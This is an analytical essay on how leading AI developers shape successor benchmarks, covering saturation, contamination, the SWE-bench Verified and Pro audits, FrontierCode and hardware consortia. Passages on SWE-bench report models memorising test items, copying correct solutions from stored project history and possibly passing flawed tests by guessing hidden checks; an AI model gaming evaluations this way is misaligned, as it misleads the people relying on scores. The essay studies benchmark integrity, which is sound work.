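# How the developers that top AI leaderboards influence the benchmarks that come next

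## How a benchmark is made, and where a leading developer can influence it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or errands on a simulated computer, and the rule turns a system's answers into a score, often the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured height.

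Benchmark scores matter to both developers and regulators. Companies quote them when they launch a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one test.

AI benchmarks stop separating the best systems, often quickly. Someone then builds a successor benchmark, which replaces or extends the old one. Incumbents, the developers whose systems are at or near the top of the current leaderboard, have the most at stake in its design. They are also unusually well placed to help make it.

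### Why benchmarks wear out

The usual reason for making a new benchmark is saturation, the point at which top systems score so high that the existing benchmark no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). The resulting ratio, R, goes into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. For a 400-question test on which the best model gets 92% and the fifth-best gets 88%, the index is about 0.84. The paper counts 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 language benchmarks it examined met that threshold.

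The finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated depends partly on a convention. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n of them. With all 400 questions counted, the example above drops from 0.84 to about 0.03. Across the paper's own data, using the full count barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The ranking from least to most saturated is therefore fairly reliable, but the number counted as saturated is less so. The speed of saturation is less in doubt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, finds that tests their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

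Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, spoils a test differently. It raises scores because the model has already seen the material, and no one can tell from the score alone by how much. The standard defence is a held-out set, meaning test items that the makers keep from developers so that models cannot have trained on them. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones, but only four of their 60 were private, and a private test can still become too easy.

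Some tests are also faulty. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, for years the standard multiple-choice exam for language models. That error rate is more than enough to obscure a two-point lead. Tests also become less relevant as the abilities people care about change. A multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of AI agents, which work through a task over many steps with software tools, and Stanford HAI considers the tests for tool use and for teamwork between humans and AI still underdeveloped.

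### The decisions, one at a time

*BetterBench* (2024) divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. A developer's influence is easier to trace when the process is divided further, into eight decisions: what to measure, who writes the items, which items to keep, how to score the answers, which software runs the test, who sees the data, who may submit, and when to retire the benchmark.

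A few academics may take all eight, or a consortium may, which is an organisation of competing companies that jointly defines a benchmark and its rules. *The Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC)* (2023) describes how one consortium does this in part of the database industry. A members' council votes to set up a task force of interested members, the task force drafts the benchmark, and the council votes again to accept the finished version. The process takes at least two years, which is longer than many AI benchmarks now stay useful.

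To decide what to measure, benchmark designers need to know where the best systems fail, and that knowledge is scarce. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test at launch, to leave room for improvement. To aim for that range, designers have to run leading models on draft questions, and only a model's developer can run it before its release.

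Writing benchmark items takes expert labour, which costs more as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an item's power to separate systems as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, z is the item's exposure to contamination or deliberate optimisation, and φ is a curve that peaks at zero. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, so each advance in c makes the next useful item harder to write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply. They support this with pay data from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The premium over a worker's normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Micro1 sells this labour, and the data mix training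 work with evaluation, so the figure is suggestive at best. A developer that already hires such experts to produce training data has the recruiters, contracts and budget in place, while a university group usually has to start from nothing.

**Which items to keep.** Makers draft more questions than they use, then drop the ones that are ambiguous, wrong or too easy. Finding the easy ones also requires access to strong models. The choice of items can favor a company's systems even if the scoring formula doesn't change. Esposito and Zhang write influence at this step as ω = ω⁰ + λℓa. An item's final weight ω is the weight ω⁰ it would otherwise have had, plus an adjustment that depends on the company's effort (ℓ), whether the item suits its systems (a), and how far the design process gives way to pressure (λ). If weights can only be one or zero, the formula describes including or excluding items,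 which they consider the more common form of influence.

**How to score the answers.** An answer key works for multiple choice, and a program can check code. For essays or open-ended research, makers increasingly use a model judge, an AI model that grades other models' answers. A good judge has to be a capable model, and the leading developers make those. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to check such judges against human graders on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic grading pulls a test towards whatever a machine can easily score. Smaller choices also affect which kinds of system score well, such as whether to count the best of several attempts or the average.

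**Which harness.** The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and records its answers. Agents' results depend heavily on it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of test results, contains runs of two Claude models under two harnesses, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code cost less with both models, but it raised accuracy substantially with one and lowered it with the other. A developer that builds harnesses for its own products knows which set-up gets the best results from its models, while a test maker ranking a dozen models with one harness usually lacks that knowledge.

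Running the test also costs money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three leading models. A related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost up to $2,270. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of any given level of performance has fallen sharply but the cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen, probably because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent ranking built on 21,730 agent runs, could afford only one run per task for most of its evaluations, so it has no error bars. It also repeatedly hit providers' limits on the number of requests, and had to run tests one after another or negotiate special access. A developer testing its own model doesn't have to pay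 its own list price or stay within its own request limits.

**Who sees the data.** A developer that helped write or pay for a test may hold questions that its rivals have never seen. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, even an outsider with a secret test has to send the questions there to test the model, which partly exposes them.

A benchmark's submission rules determine how many attempts each developer gets, whether unreleased models are allowed, and whether developers can report their own scores or need an independent run. Looser rules favor developers with many model variants and the compute to test them all.

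**When to retire the test.** San Joaquin and colleagues list saturation, contamination, high error rates and obsolete tasks among the reasons to retire a benchmark. They say AI companies have little incentive to retire a test their models lead, and its makers may also resist, to protect their earlier work. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers set the retirement criteria when they design the benchmark, before anyone knows who will be leading.

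The worry is entrenchment, in which a developer gains a lasting advantage because its choices are built into the tests used to judge every developer. A choice of task or harness can carry over from one benchmark to its successor, because benchmark makers often start from the old design. Its effect can therefore last longer than that of a lucky score, which matters only until the next model comes out.

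### Telling influence from advantage

Having more resources at every step is an opportunity, and complaints about industry influence often treat the opportunity as proof. It helps to ask three things about each design decision:

1. Did a leading developer have a say in it?
2. Did the decision change as a result?
3. Did the change favour that developer?

Author lists, contracts and funding statements can usually show whether a developer had a say in a benchmark's design. It is harder to establish whether the developer's input changed a decision, because that requires comparing a draft or minutes with the final version. Finding out whom the change favoured requires scoring the same systems under both designs, which test makers rarely do in public.

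*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design (what to test, and by what rules) from authority over its infrastructure (the compute, data, funding and model access it depends on). Within design, it separates setting the rules from contributing tasks under somebody else's rules. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Those teams were not AI companies, so the finding applies to AI developers only by analogy. An engineer who contributes fifty questions to a benchmark may have had no say over anything else, while a company with no part in the design may have a great deal of leverage because it supplies the model access.

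Suppose a university group plans a coding benchmark with 300 short bug fixes and 100 long projects. Developer A, the current leader, solves 90% of the bug fixes and 40% of the projects, while developer B solves 80% and 50%. An engineer from A sits on the advisory board, argues that bug fixes are nearly saturated, and persuades the group to use 200 of each. If every task counts equally, A would have led by 77.5% to 72.5% under the original plan, but the two developers now tie at 65%.

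| Design | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan (300 fixes, 100 projects) | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| After the engineer's advice (200 and 200) | 65% | 65% |
| If the advice had gone the other way (350 and 50) | 83.75% | 76.25% |

A had a say and the decision changed, and the change wiped out A's lead. Had the engineer pushed for more bug fixes, the answers about the say and the change would have been the same, and A's lead would have grown by half. A list of the board's members looks identical in both cases. (Even the table may not be the last word. If A has an unreleased model that is very good at long projects, the advice that looks generous today will pay off in the spring.)

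### What incumbents bring, and what they stand to gain

One reason to involve leading developers is that they run the strongest models every day, so they are likely to notice early when a test no longer separates those models or a question has a wrong answer key. Public bodies also draw on this knowledge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards institute, credits part of that guidance to experience of testing frontier models alongside leading American AI organisations.

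Benchmarks also need funding. A good benchmark is a public good: everyone can use it, and whoever paid for it captures only part of the benefit. Esposito and Zhang call that part α, a fraction below one. A private funder stops spending once α times the social benefit of another dollar is less than a dollar, which is sooner than would be best for society. By this argument, there are already too few good benchmarks, and refusing money from the richest funders could mean even fewer. Leading developers also have a reason to want accurate benchmarks, because they use them to guide their research.

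The case against uses the same economics. If scores bring customers, prestige or regulatory approval, a company gains by moving a test towards what its systems do well. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the incentive to do this grows with the stakes and with λ, the pliability of the design process. The model does not measure how often companies act on that incentive. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) makes a broader argument that doesn't assume bad faith. Whoever defines a prominent benchmark decides what a whole field of researchers will work on, so if well-funded companies do most of the defining, smaller groups end up competing on terms they did not set. This happens through a series of choices that each look reasonable. For example, an engineer may sincerely believe that handling long coding projects is the ability that matters most, partly because their employer has spent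 the year working on it.

Branford and Kraft's argument is philosophical, and it is strongest on how such harm could arise. The size of the harm depends on facts they do not measure, such as how concentrated the authorship of benchmarks is. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from their review that no benchmark is neutral. That would include one written by academics with no industry ties, who also have favourite problems and methods. The alternative to an incumbent's test is therefore a test with somebody else's slant, or quite possibly no new test that year. The risk also depends on the kind of help a developer gives. A developer can provide a list of broken questions, or a grant, and leave the choice of items and scoring to others. The objection is much stronger when the company that provides the help also chooses the items and scoring.

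## Who writes the next benchmark, and who retires the old one

Branford and Kraft's worry about who defines prominent benchmarks is justified only if a few organisations write most of them, and there were signs of this before chatbots arrived. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the popular ones.

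### How concentrated authorship is

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) provides the fullest measurement for language models, comparing two public lists. The Stanford list supplied 418 AI models released between January 2018 and February 2025. The list from the software company Evidently AI had 248 benchmarks as of June 2025, and 134 of them met the study's requirement that the paper, code and data all be public.

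They then scored each benchmark b by how much attention it had attracted:

a_b = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 log(1 + stars)

Stars are the bookmarks that programmers give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. An institution's "authority" is the sum of its shares in the benchmarks its staff helped write, where n_b is the number of institutions behind benchmark b:

A_i = Σ a_b / n_b

A benchmark with 1,000 citations, 400 stars and three institutions scores about 6.9 + 1.5 = 8.4, so each institution gets 2.8. Because the score uses logarithms, ten times as many citations would add only about 2.3. Four obscure benchmarks with ten citations each and no stars would give a sole author 9.6, more than the well-known benchmark gives its three institutions combined. The measure therefore favours institutions that publish many benchmarks over a lab that publishes a single widely used one.

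On this measure, the top institution of 424 holds about 31% of all authority, the top three hold nearly half, and the top ten hold over 60%. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produce 83% of the benchmarks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one party has everything, is 0.89. By comparison, the most prolific model developer accounts for about 17% of models. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than model-building.

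The direction of that finding is plausible, but I wouldn't lean on the exact numbers.

The study reports a Herfindahl index, another measure of concentration, of 0.042 for the whole field. But the index is the sum of the squared shares, so a 31% share alone would contribute about 0.096. The Gini figures are also inconsistent. One robustness check starts from 0.675, and the chart of countries shows almost the same value, 0.89, as the text gives for institutions. At least some of these figures must come from different calculations, though even a Gini of 0.675 would be quite unequal.

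The data on who wrote what are also rough. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, inferred each author's institution from the paper's title and year, and "unknown" comes seventh in the ranking of institutions by number of links to authors and benchmarks. Google comes first there with about 420 links. BIG-bench, a huge collaboration that Google led, has about 450, so that one project may explain much of Google's position. (Google's philanthropic arm paid for part of the study, which states that funders had no role in it.)

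The study's bigger limitation on the question of incumbents is that it ranks institutions by influence without accounting for how their models perform. Six of the top ten by links are universities. OpenAI is tenth, and Anthropic is not on the list. Influence is concentrated, but much of it lies with universities that have no model at the top of a leaderboard, such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua.

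Cebrian and colleagues also simulated what produces concentration. At each step, a new evaluator either publishes a new benchmark, with probability γ, or picks an existing one. The chance of picking a given benchmark is proportional to A^1.5 × exp(−βO), where A is the benchmark's popularity so far and O is a debt that grows each time people reuse it. The exponent of 1.5 makes popular benchmarks pull further ahead, while β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused ones. With almost no new benchmarks, one benchmark dominated regardless of β. Once γ passed about one in 10,000, the Herfindahl index fell below 0.2, and a higher β made little difference.

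So in the model, new tests reduced concentration far more than distaste for old ones did. The threshold looks odd, though, because a run of 10,000 steps at that rate adds about one benchmark on average, and an index below 0.2 needs at least six. The simulation also doesn't include companies. If the same three labs wrote every new benchmark, concentration among tests would fall without reducing concentration among authors.

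### Whether labs do better on their own tests

Labs use their own tests to sell their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch announcement for a coding model, lists six benchmarks, and OpenAI wrote at least two of them, GDPval and SWE-Lancer. Even a lab acting in good faith could gain from using its own tests if the same priorities shape its tests and its training.

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure professional work, such as making spreadsheets and presentations, across 44 occupations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the launch results, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI's models did come first at launch on two of its other tests, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

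Later results are also mixed. The table includes two coding tests, whose history is covered below, and BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the web. The figures for GDPval and BrowseComp come from two secondary sources, BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks* and GMagazine.

| Benchmark and author | Earlier result | Later result |
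|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | April 2026: GPT-5.5 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% | July 2026, separate "AA" version: Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 Elo points |
| BrowseComp (OpenAI) | April 2026: GPT-5.5 84.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 79.3% | July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%, best listed rival 85.9% (no score for Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI's selection) | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.5 first with 80.9% | June 2026: Claude Fable 5 first with 95.0% |
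| FrontierCode (Cognition) | Version 1.1: Cognition's SWE-2 third of six | Version 2.0: SWE-2 sixth of six |

A lead of 12 Elo points is tiny: it predicts that Claude Fable 5 would win about 52% of direct comparisons.

Leading on one's own test proves little, because a strong model leads on most tests. It is more informative to compare a lab's margin over a rival on its own tests with its margin over the same rival on other tests. BestHub's figures allow a crude comparison. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points on GDPval and 5.1 on BrowseComp. On five tests that outsiders wrote (leaving out FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for), its margins were 13.3, 8.7, 0.7, −3.8 and −5.7, an average of 2.6. OpenAI's average margin was therefore about two points larger on its own tests, but the outside margins range over 19 points, so that difference could easily be noise. OpenAI also chose which tests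 to put in its launch table. A small author advantage remains possible, though a large and consistent one would be hard to reconcile with the GDPval results.

### How OpenAI took over SWE-bench

The coding benchmark SWE-bench gives the most detailed public record of one test succeeding another. Researchers at Princeton released it in 2023. Each problem came from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model received the report or request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and had to write the change. Hidden tests checked that the change worked and broke nothing else. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, the field ignored SWE-bench at first, and it became the standard after Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin.

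OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company defined a medium level of autonomy risk partly by a model's ability to do software engineering on its own. OpenAI's staff noticed that models were failing some problems because the problems were faulty. The company hired nearly a hundred software engineers, had three of them independently review each of 1,699 problems, and published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

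OpenAI's input plainly changed the test, but it is less clear whom the change favoured. Removing impossible problems raises every developer's percentage score, and would have helped OpenAI in particular only if its models had failed the discarded problems more often than its rivals' models had.

Every lab then began quoting its Verified score. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the benchmark. It based this decision on two investigations.

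The first was an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected valid solutions. One problem, for example, was to change a diagram tool, but its tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for features that nobody had asked for.

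The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems the auditors looked at, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. There may be more among the 362 problems the auditors skipped because an OpenAI model could already solve them.

The second investigation looked for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI had first noticed signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software. The published examples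 establish that contamination existed, but not how many points it added to each developer's score, which a comparison between developers would require.

If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. By June 2026, however, Digital Applied (2026) was reporting a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That score means failing only 25 problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have seen the answers or become very good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or some of the problems may have been easier to solve than the auditors thought.

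### Whether OpenAI led on the test it recommended

OpenAI told other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale holds back the other 858. The public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on their code, and OpenAI's contamination check found far less memorisation of these tasks.

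OpenAI's recommendation of Pro would look disinterested if the company had been trailing on that benchmark, which is how the host of Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* saw it when he interviewed two OpenAI researchers that day. He called the endorsement "charitable" on the grounds that even Google's Gemini 3 did better on Pro than OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

That was true on Scale's own leaderboard. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3%, against 41.8% for GPT-5 and 41.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Each score has a margin of about 3.5 points, so the order isn't certain. But 18 days before its recommendation, OpenAI had announced a "new industry high" of 56.8% on Pro for GPT-5.3-Codex, which isn't on Scale's list. That April, Quesma (2026) charted developers' self-reported scores, and OpenAI's models still held the top two places if we exclude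 products that add another company's agent software.

The two rankings differ mainly because OpenAI and Scale used different set-ups to run the test. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and Scale measured 41.0% for the same model. That 15-point difference is several times larger than the gap between OpenAI and its rivals on either list. So OpenAI recommended a test that it led in its own results but trailed on in Scale's. The recommendation is weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't acting out of self-interest, and would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI hadn't just advertised its lead.

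### The retraction

The day after OpenAI's announcement, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. Many of the tests barely checked the intended feature. One problem asked for user registration without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another, the original programmers had written a bug into their tests, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would fail. The audit relied heavily on Claude to analyse the problems, which may have biased the results, but anyone can inspect examples like these. A commenter who later checked the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable.

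In mid-June Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replaced Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had been copying the correct solution from a project's stored history. The swap raised OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8 (73) and just behind the same agent with Claude Fable 5 (77). The change favoured an incumbent, but nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI had any part in it, so a gain like this is not enough on its own to show influence.

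OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July, estimating that about 30% of it was faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

The next day it released GPT-5.6. The new flagship scored 64.6% on Pro, against 80% for Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) suggested in *GPT-5.6* that this "may help explain" the timing of the audit.

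The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI gave up Verified when a rival led it, recommended Pro when it claimed to lead there, and withdrew the recommendation when it was 15 points behind. This roughly fits San Joaquin and colleagues' point that companies have little incentive to retire tests they lead. However, benchmarks wearing out normally would also produce this sequence. OpenAI published its audits of Verified and Pro when the best scores were 80.9% and 80.3%, respectively, which is about where faulty problems start to make up most of the remaining failures. Outsiders had also already found the same kinds of fault in Pro, so the audit's main finding doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

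Scoring Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the sound tasks alone would have helped to settle whom the retraction favoured. Claude Fable 5 passed about 113 more of the public tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. At least 200 tasks in the set were broken, so its whole lead could in principle have come from those, perhaps because some tests were too lenient, but the lead might also have been just as large without them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks every leaderboard to publish a second score on any cleaner subset as part of an audit trail.

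It would also help to see how OpenAI treats a saturated benchmark that it leads. BrowseComp is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI wrote it and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 90.4% on it by July.

### FrontierCode, written by a company with its own model

OpenAI named no replacement for Pro but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write from scratch, instead of more tasks taken from old project histories. Cognition, whose Devin had helped make SWE-bench famous, was already building something similar. Open-source maintainers write the grading criteria for its FrontierCode series, which aims to measure whether they would accept a change into their code.

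There was a good reason to want this. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed Verified's tests. (METR, an independent evaluator, adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human would.)

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) came out in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those of version 1.1. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the rest receive a weighted score. Cognition also published scores for the same models under the old design and the new one:

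| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Cognition controlled the design and changed it, and the change hurt SWE-2, which its name suggests is one of Cognition's own models, more than any other model in the table. The change also widened the two leaders' advantage over the rest from a few points to at least 14. A good successor should widen that gap if the two leaders really are better at large tasks.

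SWE-2 may instead have fallen because the new tasks were unfamiliar. Cognition could test the model against version 1.1 throughout development, so its third place on that version may have reflected familiarity with the test. The published scores are consistent with either explanation.

Cognition's influence is easier to see in what it chose to measure. It says the benchmark's aims come from its experience selling Devin, where models misread what users want, ignore unstated constraints and fail to foresee the long-term effects of a change. These problems are sensible to test, but they are the ones that matter to a company selling autonomous coding agents. A company selling a quick code-completion tool would probably have chosen others.

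### What happens after a developer calls a benchmark finished

Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-bench long before OpenAI retired Verified, according to Latent Space. The firm also dropped Pro some weeks before OpenAI did. But OpenAI had unusual standing to retire Verified, because it had assembled the test and was admitting to flaws in its own work. The same Latent Space article described the retirement as a move that only OpenAI could have made.

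Others did move to SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it switched its public dashboard because developers were shifting to the newer test. A large developer's decision probably has most of its influence this way. Buyers and journalists compare the scores in launch announcements, so when a leading lab stops publishing its score on a test, its rivals' scores lose their main point of comparison.

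Even so, OpenAI could not end Verified by itself. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that the research group was still updating its software for running the test in March 2026. In June, four months after OpenAI's announcement, Digital Applied still called Verified the benchmark quoted in every coding-model launch. Developers had themselves reported 99 of the 100 scores on the leaderboard that Digital Applied consulted.

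## Benchmarks set by committees of competitors

OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, and tell other developers to do the same, without anyone's approval. In a consortium, a leading company needs its rivals to agree, which should make it harder to get a self-serving test adopted. The longest records of such consortia come from the computer industry, where competitors have written benchmarks together since the late 1980s. Their tests rank hardware and databases instead of AI models, but the conflict of interest is the same, because every company on the committee wants a good score.

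### From proposal to published score

The process is easiest to follow in MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computer hardware can train an AI model or run a trained one. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs MLPerf and other projects, such as the safety benchmark AILuminate.

Under the MLPerf rules of May 2024, a working group starts planning about 28 weeks before companies submit their results. It first decides how many tests it can handle. Members then propose subject areas to add or drop, and the group votes if it can't reach a consensus in a meeting or two. A task force drafts each new test, ideally within two months. An advisory board, which is supposed to bring in people who won't be submitting results, then approves the draft, rejects it or asks for changes. Finally, the working group has to accept the approved version by consensus or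 a vote. Each test comes with a reference implementation, working code that shows what submitters' own versions have to do.

Most of the choices that could favour one competitor come before that final vote. An MLCommons checklist for task force leaders has them settle the dataset, the model, the software framework, the hardware for the reference code, the target quality and the settings that submitters may tune. It also suggests asking members which batch sizes they are aiming for (the number of training examples a system processes before each update to the model). This is sensible, since a test that suits nobody's systems would attract no results, but it also makes the submitters' plans an input to the design. By the time members vote, the test is nearly finished and they are under deadline pressure. Each company has only one vote, so a dominant company's main advantage is probably its ability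 to spare engineers for task forces.

The MLPerf task force made a choice of this kind when it built a training test on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with open weights. It found that the model ran efficiently with batches of about 500 to 2,000, but set the minimum at 15,360 (MLCommons, 2026). Its two main reasons were that DeepSeek's own training had peaked at that size and that small batches would allow "hero runs" that don't resemble real training.

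Both reasons are plausible, but the rule also suits companies with enormous clusters. Large batches are easier to divide among thousands of chips. Models trained with small batches usually reach the target quality after fewer examples, so the rule removes an option that could have helped smaller systems. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, later recorded a time of 2.02 minutes using 8,192 chips. The reference code also used Nvidia's software. MLCommons doesn't name the task force's members or say who proposed the minimum, so we can't tell whether Nvidia was involved.

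### How the TPC began, and what its members changed

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) has dealt with these problems since 1988. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is the main account of its early years. Shanley wrote it on the council's behalf and drew heavily on an earlier history by the council's founder, Omri Serlin. He probably treats the council's motives kindly, though he is frank about several of its failures.

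In the mid-1980s, companies that sold computers and databases were competing over transaction processing, which means handling a stream of small updates such as cash-machine withdrawals. They advertised scores on TP1, a test from IBM. Nobody supervised the test, and it inflated scores by leaving out the network and the time users spend thinking. In April 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others from universities and industry anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit, in the magazine *Datamation*. It included the network and users' thinking time, and 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. Companies also had to state the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance.

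Companies then advertised scores on DebitCredit too, often after deleting the requirements that slowed their systems. Serlin, an industry analyst, spent much of 1988 campaigning for a body that could enforce the rules, and on 10 August he persuaded eight companies to form the TPC.

Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989 and kept most of DebitCredit's design. The members loosened the response-time rule, however, requiring only 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds. They also cut the number of simulated terminals and allowed tests on a local network instead of a wide-area one. But they made the test harder in other ways, adding tougher checks that the database kept its records reliable and requiring every company to publish a full report of how it had run the test.

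A looser time limit raises the score of any system that could handle more transactions by answering some of them more slowly. Shanley doesn't say who asked for the change or which companies gained most from it. It could have been a favour to particular members, or a concession needed to get eight competitors to sign any agreement.

TPC-A was a success. Four years after the first results, 33 companies were publishing scores on TPC benchmarks, and 115 systems had TPC-A scores. The best score eventually rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley concedes that real performance hadn't improved nearly as much. Companies had barely tuned their first entries, and they later learned from one another how to run the test to get the best scores. They also fixed real faults in their products that the benchmark had exposed.

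### The bloc that won TPC-B

The council's next benchmark came from a dispute over what to measure. Some members sold complete systems, but others sold only servers or database software. Those others wanted a test that ran TPC-A's banking transaction without the network and terminals, much as TP1 had. They argued that this was closer to what their customers bought.

Their opponents thought the change would put less load on important parts of the system and produce artificially high speeds. They expected systems to look cheaper too, since the price would not have to include the network and terminals. They also expected buyers to confuse the two tests, because both reported transactions per second. The server and database companies won anyway, and the TPC published TPC-B in August 1990.

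The first TPC-B result was $4,167 per transaction per second, compared with $25,500 for the first TPC-A result. The difference is in the direction the opponents had predicted, but the results came from different systems about a year apart, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the new rules.

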